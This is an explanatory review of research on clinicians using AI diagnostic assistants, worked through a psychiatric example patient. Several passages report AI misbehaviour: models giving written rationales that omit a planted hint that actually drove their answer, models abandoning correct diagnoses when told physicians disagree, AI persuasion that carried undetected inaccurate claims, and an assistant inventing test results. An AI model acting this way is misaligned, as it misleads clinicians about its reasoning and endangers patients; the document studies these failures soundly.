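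*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez describes. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 points worse to 8 better, so it is uncertain whether GPT-4 helped them. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. That comparison used three attempts at six vignettes.

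The researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the physicians had to write their own questions, and eight of the 50 had never used a language model. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how people used the model rather than a refusal to accept its answers. But Everett and colleagues also found no complementarity with a purpose-built assistant. In the Madrid consultations, doctors with the assistant did not differ significantly from the assistant alone.

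Pooled results from such trials are inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten studies published up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only two could be combined for accuracy. On average, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, was too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. Scores for diagnosis and management, also pooled from two studies, rose by about five points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1), but a new study could be expected to find anything from a 32-point fall to a 41-point rise. In the studies that also tested a model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

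The psychiatric experiments show no sign of complementarity. Clinicians choosing antidepressants scored 0.356 with recommendations that would have scored 0.667 alone. In the autism study, ADIS was right on 76% of the decisions made with it, but the participants who used it were right on 57%. These comparisons do not show that either tool would outperform clinicians in practice, because the researchers set how often the advice was wrong, and neither tool was a language-model assistant that clinicians could question.

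A psychiatric service that requires a clinician to make every diagnosis may not care much about complementarity. It needs only augmentation, so raising a clinician's accuracy from 70% to 77% is worthwhile even if the assistant alone would reach 80%. For a service considering allocation, the three-point gap would be a reason to let the assistant decide.

Most of these experiments also gave the clinician and the system the same text, which removed the clinician's best chance of adding something. A much better test of what clinicians contribute would let them gather more information and record whether they looked for it before or after seeing the advice.

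## Whether explanations and stated confidence help clinicians know when to trust

In both psychiatric experiments on wrong advice, clinicians were about as confident when the advice was wrong as when it was right. Developers add explanations and confidence figures to help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

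### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose an assistant suggests major depression for Ms A, and a prediction model connected to it gives a 30% probability of bipolar disorder. The assistant could show her clinician four kinds of information.

| What the assistant shows | Example for Ms A | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the record | The sister's account of the unusual week, linked to the original note | The assistant misquoted the note |
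| Criteria applied | The DSM-5-TR criteria for hypomania, each marked met, not met or unknown | The assistant counted "little sleep" as a reduced need for sleep |
| Influence of each input | A past prescription of quetiapine raised the probability from 15% to 30% | The prediction model treated a drug she took for insomnia as a sign of bipolar disorder |
| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing that her low mood began before her heavier drinking | The argument assumes a date that nobody has established |

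The clinician can check the quoted evidence against the notes and the listed criteria against DSM-5-TR. When information is missing, the clinician can also see what to ask from the criteria marked "unknown".

The influence of an input is harder to check. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that the common methods for estimating it show which inputs mattered most, but not what the model has learned about them. Ms A's clinician would see that quetiapine raised the probability but would have to guess why.

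A written rationale is the easiest to read and can include the other three kinds of information. But a clinician cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes how the system reached its answer.

### When the stated reasons did not produce the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains that a rationale can be accurate and complete without being faithful. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

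Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. For each answer, the model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words from the question that supported each step. The researchers then deleted the quoted text for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

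The researchers think this probably means that many of the stated reasons played no part in the answer. But a reason can contribute to an answer even if removing it doesn't change the answer. If Ms A had six of the nine symptoms of a depressive episode, deleting any one of them would leave five, which is still enough for the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time underestimates how much the steps matter together.

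They also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but the two rates are calculated over very different numbers of questions. The improvement rate covers only the questions a model first answered wrongly, which for ChatGPT were eight out of 100. Across all the questions, every model's accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, the researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, the models still chose it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases with a wrong hint, but chose the hinted option 80% of the time.

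A referral letter headed "depression" could influence an assistant in the same way, although probably less than an explicit statement of the correct answer. The assistant might then justify a diagnosis of major depression by citing Ms A's low mood and poor concentration, without mentioning the letter. Her clinician would see the letter and the assistant agree, even though the assistant had taken its diagnosis from the letter.

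A service cannot assume that an assistant's explanations are reliable just because its diagnoses usually are. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that in clinical decision support, correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. It also reports that a model could answer consistently, or several models could agree, even when the reasoning behind the answers differed or was produced after the fact.

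Ms A's clinician can still use an unfaithful rationale if its claims are true and sufficient for the diagnosis. Faithfulness matters more when the clinician wants to know whether something improper, such as Ms A's ethnicity, affected the answer, or whether the assistant will reason soundly about the next patient.

The accuracy of an explanation matters most when an assistant explains another model's prediction, because the clinician cannot verify a figure such as the 30% probability by rereading the notes. Developers could give the assistant the estimated influence of each input and block any rationale that cites information the prediction model never had, such as the sister's account. Such a block would not catch a rationale that exaggerates the influence of family history, because the prediction model did receive that information. To test that claim, the software would have to change the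 family history and run the prediction again.

### Experiments with prediction models

The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues also compared recommendations that had no explanation with recommendations that had one of three types. A "placebo" explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A feature-based explanation highlighted four parts of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. A heuristic explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without any recommendation.

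| Explanation | Score after a right recommendation | Score after a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made a significant difference when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, only clinicians who saw the feature-based explanation scored significantly lower than they did unaided. The results support Jacobs and colleagues' conclusion that explanations are not enough to prevent overreliance. They don't establish that highlighting features added to the harm of a wrong recommendation, because scores after wrong recommendations did not differ significantly between types of explanation.

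The heuristic explanation had the highest score after wrong recommendations. This could be chance, but a plausible reason is that a rule about which drugs suit people with heart disease lets the clinician check whether the system accounted for a patient's heart disease correctly. Highlighting the disease only suggests that the system accounted for it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations that should have exposed a faulty model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. The participants first assessed two vignettes without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. One biased model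 gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most affected the prediction. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

| Model and explanation | Change from unaided accuracy of 73% |
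|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better). The heatmaps may have helped, but they did not undo most of the damage. Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A patch of colour over the bones shows where the model found its information, but the clinician still has to work out that the model has estimated the patient's age.

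Heatmaps added little for specialists either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when heatmaps also showed which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

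### Experiments with written rationales

A language model can give explanations in sentences, which a psychiatrist should find easier to interpret than a heatmap. The available experiments come from radiology. In one, Song and colleagues in South Korea had ten readers assess 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept incorrect ones.

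When the rationale was of higher quality, readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 1.71) and less likely to reject a right one (odds ratio 0.79). If readers would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, the first ratio would raise that to 53%. If they would otherwise reject 20% of right suggestions, the second would lower that to about 16%. In one case, ChatGPT wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, with a rationale that scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted it. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

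Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4, an older model. The advice was a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases.

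Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its short answer. Spitzer and colleagues attribute these gains to radiologists judging better whether GPT-4 was right. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support that explanation.

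| Advice | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 | 90% | 81% | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 13 | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 16 | 91% | 94% | 30% |

For the ranked list, "right" and "followed" refer to the first diagnosis. Radiologists given a step-by-step rationale followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those given a short answer, so the rationale did not noticeably help them catch errors. They were also more willing to follow a correct diagnosis when its explanation was wrong, which suggests they were not checking the explanation closely.

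Part of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it had to reason step by step. When the researchers compared only cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the rationale had no significant effect, but a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the rationale. The comparison of errors is uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases per format, and not all of these were the same across formats.

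The result for ranked lists is worrying for psychiatry, where assistants seem most useful for suggesting possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five can look complete and discourage clinicians from considering anything else. An unranked list that states the missing fact for each diagnosis might avoid this problem, but nobody has tested it.

### Persuasion and cheaper checking

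These experiments support the view that explanations mainly make clinicians more willing to accept advice. Others argue that explanations help when they make advice cheaper to check. Both can be true, because an explanation can affect a clinician's decision to check in two ways. Checking is worthwhile if:

**time needed to check < p × d × h**

Here p is the clinician's estimate of the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, and h is how many minutes the clinician would spend to prevent the error.

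Suppose Ms A's clinician thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is wrong, a check would catch half of such errors, and preventing one is worth an hour of the clinician's time. The check is then worth up to six minutes (0.2 × 0.5 × 60), so the clinician should do it if it takes five. A persuasive rationale might lower the clinician's estimate to 10% even though the suggestion is no more likely to be right. The check would then seem worth only three minutes, and the clinician would skip it. A link to the sister's exact words might shorten the check to one minute, which would make it worthwhile at either estimate.

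So far, there is stronger evidence that explanations persuade clinicians than that they help clinicians check the assistant's answer. Few experiments have tested explanations designed for quick checking. In the closest one in psychiatry, Leroy and colleagues tested an autism tool that underlined the sentences behind each criterion, and participants did no better with it. The study was very small, however, and underlining what a tool has found does not help a clinician notice what it has missed. An assistant that listed unanswered questions might do better.

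### What a confidence figure means

An assistant could also state how likely its suggestion is to be right. This helps only if the figure is accurate. The table shows two imaginary assistants that each make 100 suggestions with the same stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Right, well-calibrated assistant | Right, overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 28 |
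| 70% | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 62 |

A clinician who accepted the suggestions made with 90% confidence and carefully checked the rest would accept four errors from the well-calibrated assistant and 12 from the overconfident one. The clinician could not tell which assistant was overconfident from stated confidence alone, so someone has to compare that confidence with how often the suggestions were correct.

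A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of suggestions at each confidence level. For the overconfident assistant, the gaps are 20, 10 and 0 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 12 points (0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0). The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 20 points.

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports both measures for a system that predicts depression and PTSD from recorded interviews. For depression, adjusting the system's probabilities to match the frequencies observed in a separate group of participants reduced the expected error from 12.8 points to 2.8 and the maximum error from 50 to 16. For PTSD, the expected error was still 17 points after adjustment and the maximum was 68. The recordings included few people with PTSD, and the system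 greatly underestimated their risk.

These errors come from more than 338,000 simulated records, but those records were based on recordings of only about 190 people. The depression result shows that developers can correct a prediction model's probabilities without retraining it, though the PTSD result shows that they need enough patients with the disorder to do so.

Evidence on language models' stated confidence is less direct. In Song and colleagues' study, readers were more likely to make good use of a suggestion when the model's confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82). But this does not show that suggestions with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time. The study also combined two setups, one right in 76% of cases and the other in 27%, so confidence may partly have reflected which setup the reader was using.

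An assistant that suggested the right diagnosis for 74% of patients and stated 74% confidence every time would have no calibration error, but a clinician could not use that figure to decide which suggestions to check.

In psychiatry, the meaning of a confidence figure also depends on the reference standard. If developers calibrate an assistant against individual psychiatrists' diagnoses, 70% confidence in major depression means that about seven in ten patients given that figure received the diagnosis, not that seven in ten have the disorder. Ms A's clinician would probably learn more from being told that the diagnosis depends on whether Ms A needed less sleep that week.

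Without a reliable confidence figure, clinicians have to learn from experience when an assistant is wrong. The pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* made this unusually easy for its participants, who were mostly nurses. It told them after each of 21 vignettes whether the recommendation had been correct, which is much faster feedback than a psychiatrist would get. More than half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted 84% of the correct ones but also half of the wrong ones, and their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole series.

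### A traffic light for each suggestion

Qazi and colleagues had found that planted errors in GPT-4o's advice misled AI-trained physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* then tested a warning system. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to assess six general-medicine vignettes with or without the system's two cues. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

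One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic light. The trial's registration describes how the light worked:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averaged the three ratings.
3. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

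Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average about 82% and produce a red light, so one low rating could be enough to trigger a warning. If all three models were overconfident, the light would rarely turn red. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was also the model that gave the advice.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three vignettes with sound advice, the gain on the three with errors would be about 15 points. This is some of the best evidence that a simple signal can help physicians use a language model's advice. It does not show which of the two cues helped, or whether the traffic light would work as well on ordinary mistakes.

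The planted errors may have been easier for the rating models to detect than errors a model makes on its own. Different models often make the same mistakes, so all three could give a wrong diagnosis a high score. If Ms A's notes omitted the unusual week, for example, all three might rate major depression highly, and the green light would make her clinician less likely to call the sister.

A psychiatric service could test the traffic light on past cases in which its assistant made real errors. It would need to know how many of those errors received a red light. It would also need to know how many correct suggestions received one, because clinicians soon ignore a warning that appears too often.

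### Making clinicians pause

Software can also slow clinicians down, for example by asking for their own diagnosis before it shows the assistant's. Everett and colleagues found that this order gave no advantage in accuracy, and the doctors who answered first in Huang and colleagues' study ended up closer to the system's answers. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

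Committing to an answer may still help some clinicians resist bad advice. Song and colleagues found that more confident readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they did not test whether making readers commit would increase their confidence. Greater confidence could also lead clinicians to reject good advice.

*SimClinician* adds the pause later, when a psychologist tries to override the system. Its dashboard shows a patient's words, tone of voice, facial expressions and gaze alongside predicted severity scores for depression and PTSD. The psychologist can accept, raise or lower the prediction, or defer the decision. Accepting takes one click, while overriding requires an extra confirmation.

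Cenacchi and colleagues tested the design in 480,000 simulated decisions based on 276 recorded interviews. No psychologists took part. The software chose each action at random, using probabilities that depended on the predicted risk and on one of three policies, such as leaning towards higher or lower severity. Acceptance rose by about 23 percentage points with the confirmation step.

That increase followed from a rule in the program. When the confirmation step was on, the program changed any override the software chose with a probability below a set threshold into an acceptance. The simulation therefore shows what happens if weak overrides become acceptances, but not whether an extra click would have that effect on psychologists. A psychologist might click again without thinking, or use the pause to find a better reason to disagree.

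The researchers describe the confirmation step as a guardrail that improves safety, but their main results cover acceptance, decisions to raise the severity, and speed, not whether the final decisions were correct. If the step changed 23 overrides into acceptances, and the system was right in eight of those cases and the psychologist in the other 15, the service would make seven more mistakes overall. This could realistically happen, because a psychologist who disagrees often has a reason, such as something the patient did that the system misread.

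Making overrides harder can help when the default is well tested. Cenacchi and colleagues cite hospital software that reduced inappropriate prescribing by asking clinicians to justify exceptions. Psychiatric diagnosis rarely has such a dependable default. The researchers warn against treating simulated gains as clinical benefits and recommend small trials with real clinicians before anyone uses the design.

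Ms A's clinician would benefit more from a pause before accepting major depression than before rejecting it. The software could display a question about whether she has ever had several days of unusually high energy, and whether the answer came from her or from someone who knows her. Answering would take a few seconds and could prompt the call to her sister. The question should appear only when the notes do not already contain the answer, because clinicians who are interrupted often learn to click through.

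## Whether conversation supports or sways clinical judgement

An assistant can respond to a clinician's questions, new facts, alternative explanations and objections, whereas a traffic light stays the same whatever the clinician thinks of it. Ms A's clinician could ask why the assistant suggests major depression, tell it about the week her sister remembers, ask what would follow if Ms A had been drinking that week, and object that nobody knows when her low mood began.

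Conversation can also cause errors in two ways. The assistant can persuade a clinician to give up a correct diagnosis, or it can give up its own correct diagnosis when a mistaken clinician objects. An assistant that yields less easily would give up fewer correct diagnoses, but it would also argue harder for its wrong ones.

### What physicians did with a conversation

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) studied how 20 internal medicine physicians used AMIE, a Google model trained for diagnostic reasoning. The physicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, ten of them psychiatric. For each case, two physicians listed possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other references, while the other could also question AMIE.

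The conversations were short. Physicians asked AMIE about three questions per case, averaging nine words each, and its replies averaged 238 words.

| | Search | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Final lists that included the correct diagnosis | 44.5% | 51.8% |
| Cases in which the physician added the correct diagnosis | 37 | 73 |
| Cases in which the physician dropped the correct diagnosis | 12 | 11 |

These figures imply that physicians dropped about 11% of their initial correct diagnoses after using search and about 12% after using AMIE. AMIE therefore does not seem to have led them to drop correct diagnoses more often than search did. But each list had room for ten diagnoses, so a physician could add AMIE's suggestion without removing their own. A clinician who has to record one diagnosis for Ms A cannot do this. In the ten psychiatric cases, 60% of the final lists included the correct diagnosis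 whether physicians used search or AMIE, but ten cases are too few to compare the two.

In interviews afterwards, several physicians said their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards other diagnoses, and sometimes to conclusions they recognised as unsupported by the evidence. The interviews could not show how often a physician's questions led AMIE to an error that the physician did not notice.

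The researchers had also warned the physicians not to ask about information missing from the case, because a pilot study had found that such questions could make AMIE invent facts. If Ms A's clinician asked about a thyroid test that nobody had ordered, an assistant with this fault might report a normal result. AMIE was built on PaLM 2, now an old model, so newer assistants may do this less.

### When the assistant gives way

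In a small experiment, the closest to psychiatry, Shoval and colleagues (2025) adapted Solomon Asch's 1951 test of whether people follow a group that gives a wrong answer. *A controlled trial examining large language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* reports that in September 2024 they gave GPT-4o three multiple-choice tasks: matching a circle to one of three others, identifying a brain tumour on a scan, and deciding whether a child's drawing of a house indicated depression, ADHD or typical development.

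GPT-4o answered with no peer answers, after five wrong answers from supposed peers, or after a mix of right and wrong ones. In the drawing task, the supposed peers were psychiatrists. Each task had ten trials per condition.

| Correct answers (of 10) | No peer answers | Five wrong answers | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Identifying a tumour | 10 | 4 | 10 |
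| Interpreting a drawing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity increases with diagnostic uncertainty. The drawing results are striking, but the tasks differed in more than uncertainty, and ten trials of each are too few to establish a trend. The abstract describes every difference under pressure as statistically significant, although the drop from ten to eight correct circles was not (P = 0.46).

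GPT-4o may have been reasonable to change its answer in the drawing task. The researchers set the correct answers by expert consensus, so disagreement from all five psychiatrists would be good evidence against GPT-4o's answer. This reason is weaker when some of the psychiatrists gave the right answer and GPT-4o still never chose it. The task is also very different from a normal psychiatric diagnosis.

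Newer models still abandon correct answers when told that others disagree. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and two recent models, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5, on 308 exam-style questions from general medicine. After a model answered correctly, the researchers told it that one physician, three physicians or a hospital review committee disagreed, without giving a reason or naming an alternative. The table shows how often the model then switched to a wrong answer.

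| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

When the message added that a current guideline supported the model's original answer, fewer than 1% of answers changed in every condition. The models could not check this claim, so they relied on an assertion as much when they kept their answers as when they changed them.

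Clinicians usually give reasons for their answers, which makes the first row less reassuring for an ordinary consultation between one clinician and the assistant. GPT-4o adopted a physician's wrong answer in 1.2% of trials when the physician gave no support for it, and in 31.2% when the physician added a plausible but false argument. The researchers produced these arguments by telling GPT-4o that the wrong answer was correct and asking it to justify that answer.

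The clinician's stated rank also affected the models' accuracy. Correct advice attributed to a specialist raised accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.8 for Claude Sonnet 5, while the same advice attributed to a medical student lowered it by 3.2 and 4.2 points. In a clinic where a trainee takes the history, an assistant given everyone's rank might discount the advice of the person who has spent the most time with the patient.

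Citing published evidence can have the opposite effect to arguing about the case. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) made false medical claims to five models that anyone can download. After answering correctly, the models adopted the false claim in 8.7% of trials when the user cited nothing, but in only 5.7% when the user cited invented guidelines. The invented guidelines may have prompted the models to examine the claim more closely. The result may also differ from the one for false arguments because the two experiments used different models and questions.

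How often models changed their answers when challenged varied more between questions than between models. A service therefore cannot assume that an assistant that keeps its answers about infections when challenged will do the same for mood disorders.

### Changing to a third diagnosis

An assistant can also drop its diagnosis without adopting the user's. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases from general medicine. A language model played patients who insisted on a particular diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms.

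When the patient wrongly believed they had one of the case's close alternative diagnoses, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, usually to one the patient had not suggested. A patient who only expressed doubt caused more changes than most of the patients who named a disease.

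Some changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases were hard and a model's first diagnosis could be wrong. But the changes still make the assistant's answer hard to interpret. If Ms A's clinician said "I'm not sure about that" and the assistant changed its diagnosis from major depression to bipolar II disorder, the clinician might think it had found something new in the notes.

Psychiatric diagnoses commonly have close alternatives, and Ms A's three candidate diagnoses share most of their current symptoms. Psychiatric cases may therefore be especially prone to this problem, although the simulated patients were not clinicians and the cases were not chosen from psychiatry.

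### When the assistant persuades

The strongest evidence that a language model can change people's minds in conversation comes from politics and fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed the policy by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again.

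The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12. Because length and speed changed together, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

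*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews other experiments that also point to factual content as a source of persuasion. It reports conflicting results on whether tailoring a message to the individual makes it more persuasive.

More facts are not necessarily a good thing, because people struggle to recognise the false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

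These results apply only partly to clinicians. The participants were members of the public discussing policies with no agreed right answer, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. A psychiatrist knows the subject and can check a claim with the patient. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

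An assistant may still be persuasive without being asked to be. In Song and colleagues' radiology study, ChatGPT's rationales were persuasive because they were better written. AMIE answered nine-word questions with replies almost as long as those of the persuasive AI systems, and a clinician with a patient waiting cannot check the dozen claims such a reply might contain.

The effect on political opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading would not protect Ms A, because her clinician would record the diagnosis on the same day and the next clinician would start from it.

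### Designs that hold back the verdict

Some designs keep the conversation but stop the assistant from arguing for its own diagnosis. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the hypotheses a person is considering. With Ms A, it might work like this:

1. Her clinician names the diagnoses under consideration.
2. The assistant lists the facts in the notes that support each one, the facts that count against it, and the facts that are missing.
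3. The clinician adds information or another diagnosis, and the assistant updates the lists.
4. The clinician decides, without a ranking from the assistant.

The assistant in the trial by Everett and colleagues produced a similar table of evidence, but it also proposed its own diagnoses, so the table may not have caused the physicians' higher scores.

The design has two weaknesses. In the AMIE study, physicians' unaided lists omitted the correct diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases, so an assistant limited to the clinician's hypotheses would often be discussing the wrong ones. The assistant needs to be able to add a diagnosis, even without recommending it. A model can also easily make a case for a wrong answer, as the false arguments that Zhu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o show. If Ms A's clinician asked only for evidence of major depression, the assistant could supply plenty, since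 every symptom of her current episode fits.

An assistant could instead ask the clinician about the missing fact that would best separate the candidate diagnoses, then wait for the answer before choosing the next question. This gives the clinician something to find out without making a claim about the diagnosis, so there is less to defer to. Questions can still steer, as they did when Jung and colleagues' chatbot missed signs of ADHD. The evidence for this approach is indirect, because Jacobs, Everett, McDuff and their colleagues all tested systems that named treatments or diagnoses.

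A third possibility is for the assistant to make the best case against whatever diagnosis the clinician favours. The clinician would then answer the objections before recording a decision. This could counteract anchoring, which the physicians in the AMIE study also showed when they revised their lists, but the assistant would object to correct diagnoses too.

Suppose a clinician is right about 70 of 100 patients, and the challenger persuades them to drop 10% of their correct diagnoses and 30% of their wrong ones. They would lose seven correct diagnoses and gain at most nine. If they dropped 20% of the correct diagnoses instead, they would lose 14 and be worse off. A challenger helps this clinician only if it leads them to drop wrong diagnoses at more than 2.3 times the rate of correct ones (70/30). The public is poor at detecting false claims, which is a reason to doubt that clinicians would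 be this selective automatically. The software should also tell the clinician that the assistant is objecting because that is its role, since an objection it would make to any diagnosis is not a sign that this one is wrong.

### Exchanging lists of candidates

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, propose a more formal exchange:

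1. The person sends the AI a list of possible answers and a message.
2. The AI replies with its own list and a message.
3. They repeat this until the person decides to stop.
4. Once the true answer is known, the software adjusts how readily the AI will include an answer in future.

The design is meant to limit two errors. The first, "counterfactual harm", occurs when the person has listed the true answer but the AI leaves it out. The second, a failure of "complementarity", occurs when the person's final list lacks the true answer and the AI does not supply it. The researchers use "complementarity" more narrowly than usual.

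The AI scores each answer as 1 minus its estimated probability, so unlikely answers score high. It includes an answer if the score is at or below a threshold, with one threshold for answers the person has listed and another for those they haven't.

Suppose Ms A's clinician lists major depression and a substance-induced disorder. The thresholds are 0.90 for listed diagnoses and 0.75 for unlisted ones.

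| Diagnosis | Assistant's probability | Score | Threshold | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Substance-induced disorder | 15% | 0.85 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Bipolar II disorder | 30% | 0.70 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Bipolar I disorder | 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | No |

The assistant keeps the clinician's less likely candidate, the substance-induced disorder, and adds bipolar II disorder. With a single threshold of 0.75, the assistant would have dropped the substance-induced disorder, and the clinician might have dropped it too.

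After each case, the software updates the threshold for listed answers:

**new threshold = old threshold + η × (E − ε)**

E is 1 if the AI left out a true answer that the person had listed, and 0 otherwise. The target error rate is ε, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The threshold cannot fall below zero. If ε is 5% and η is 0.05, an error raises the threshold by 0.0475 and a case without an error lowers it by 0.0025. The threshold for unlisted answers changes in the same way, with its own target.

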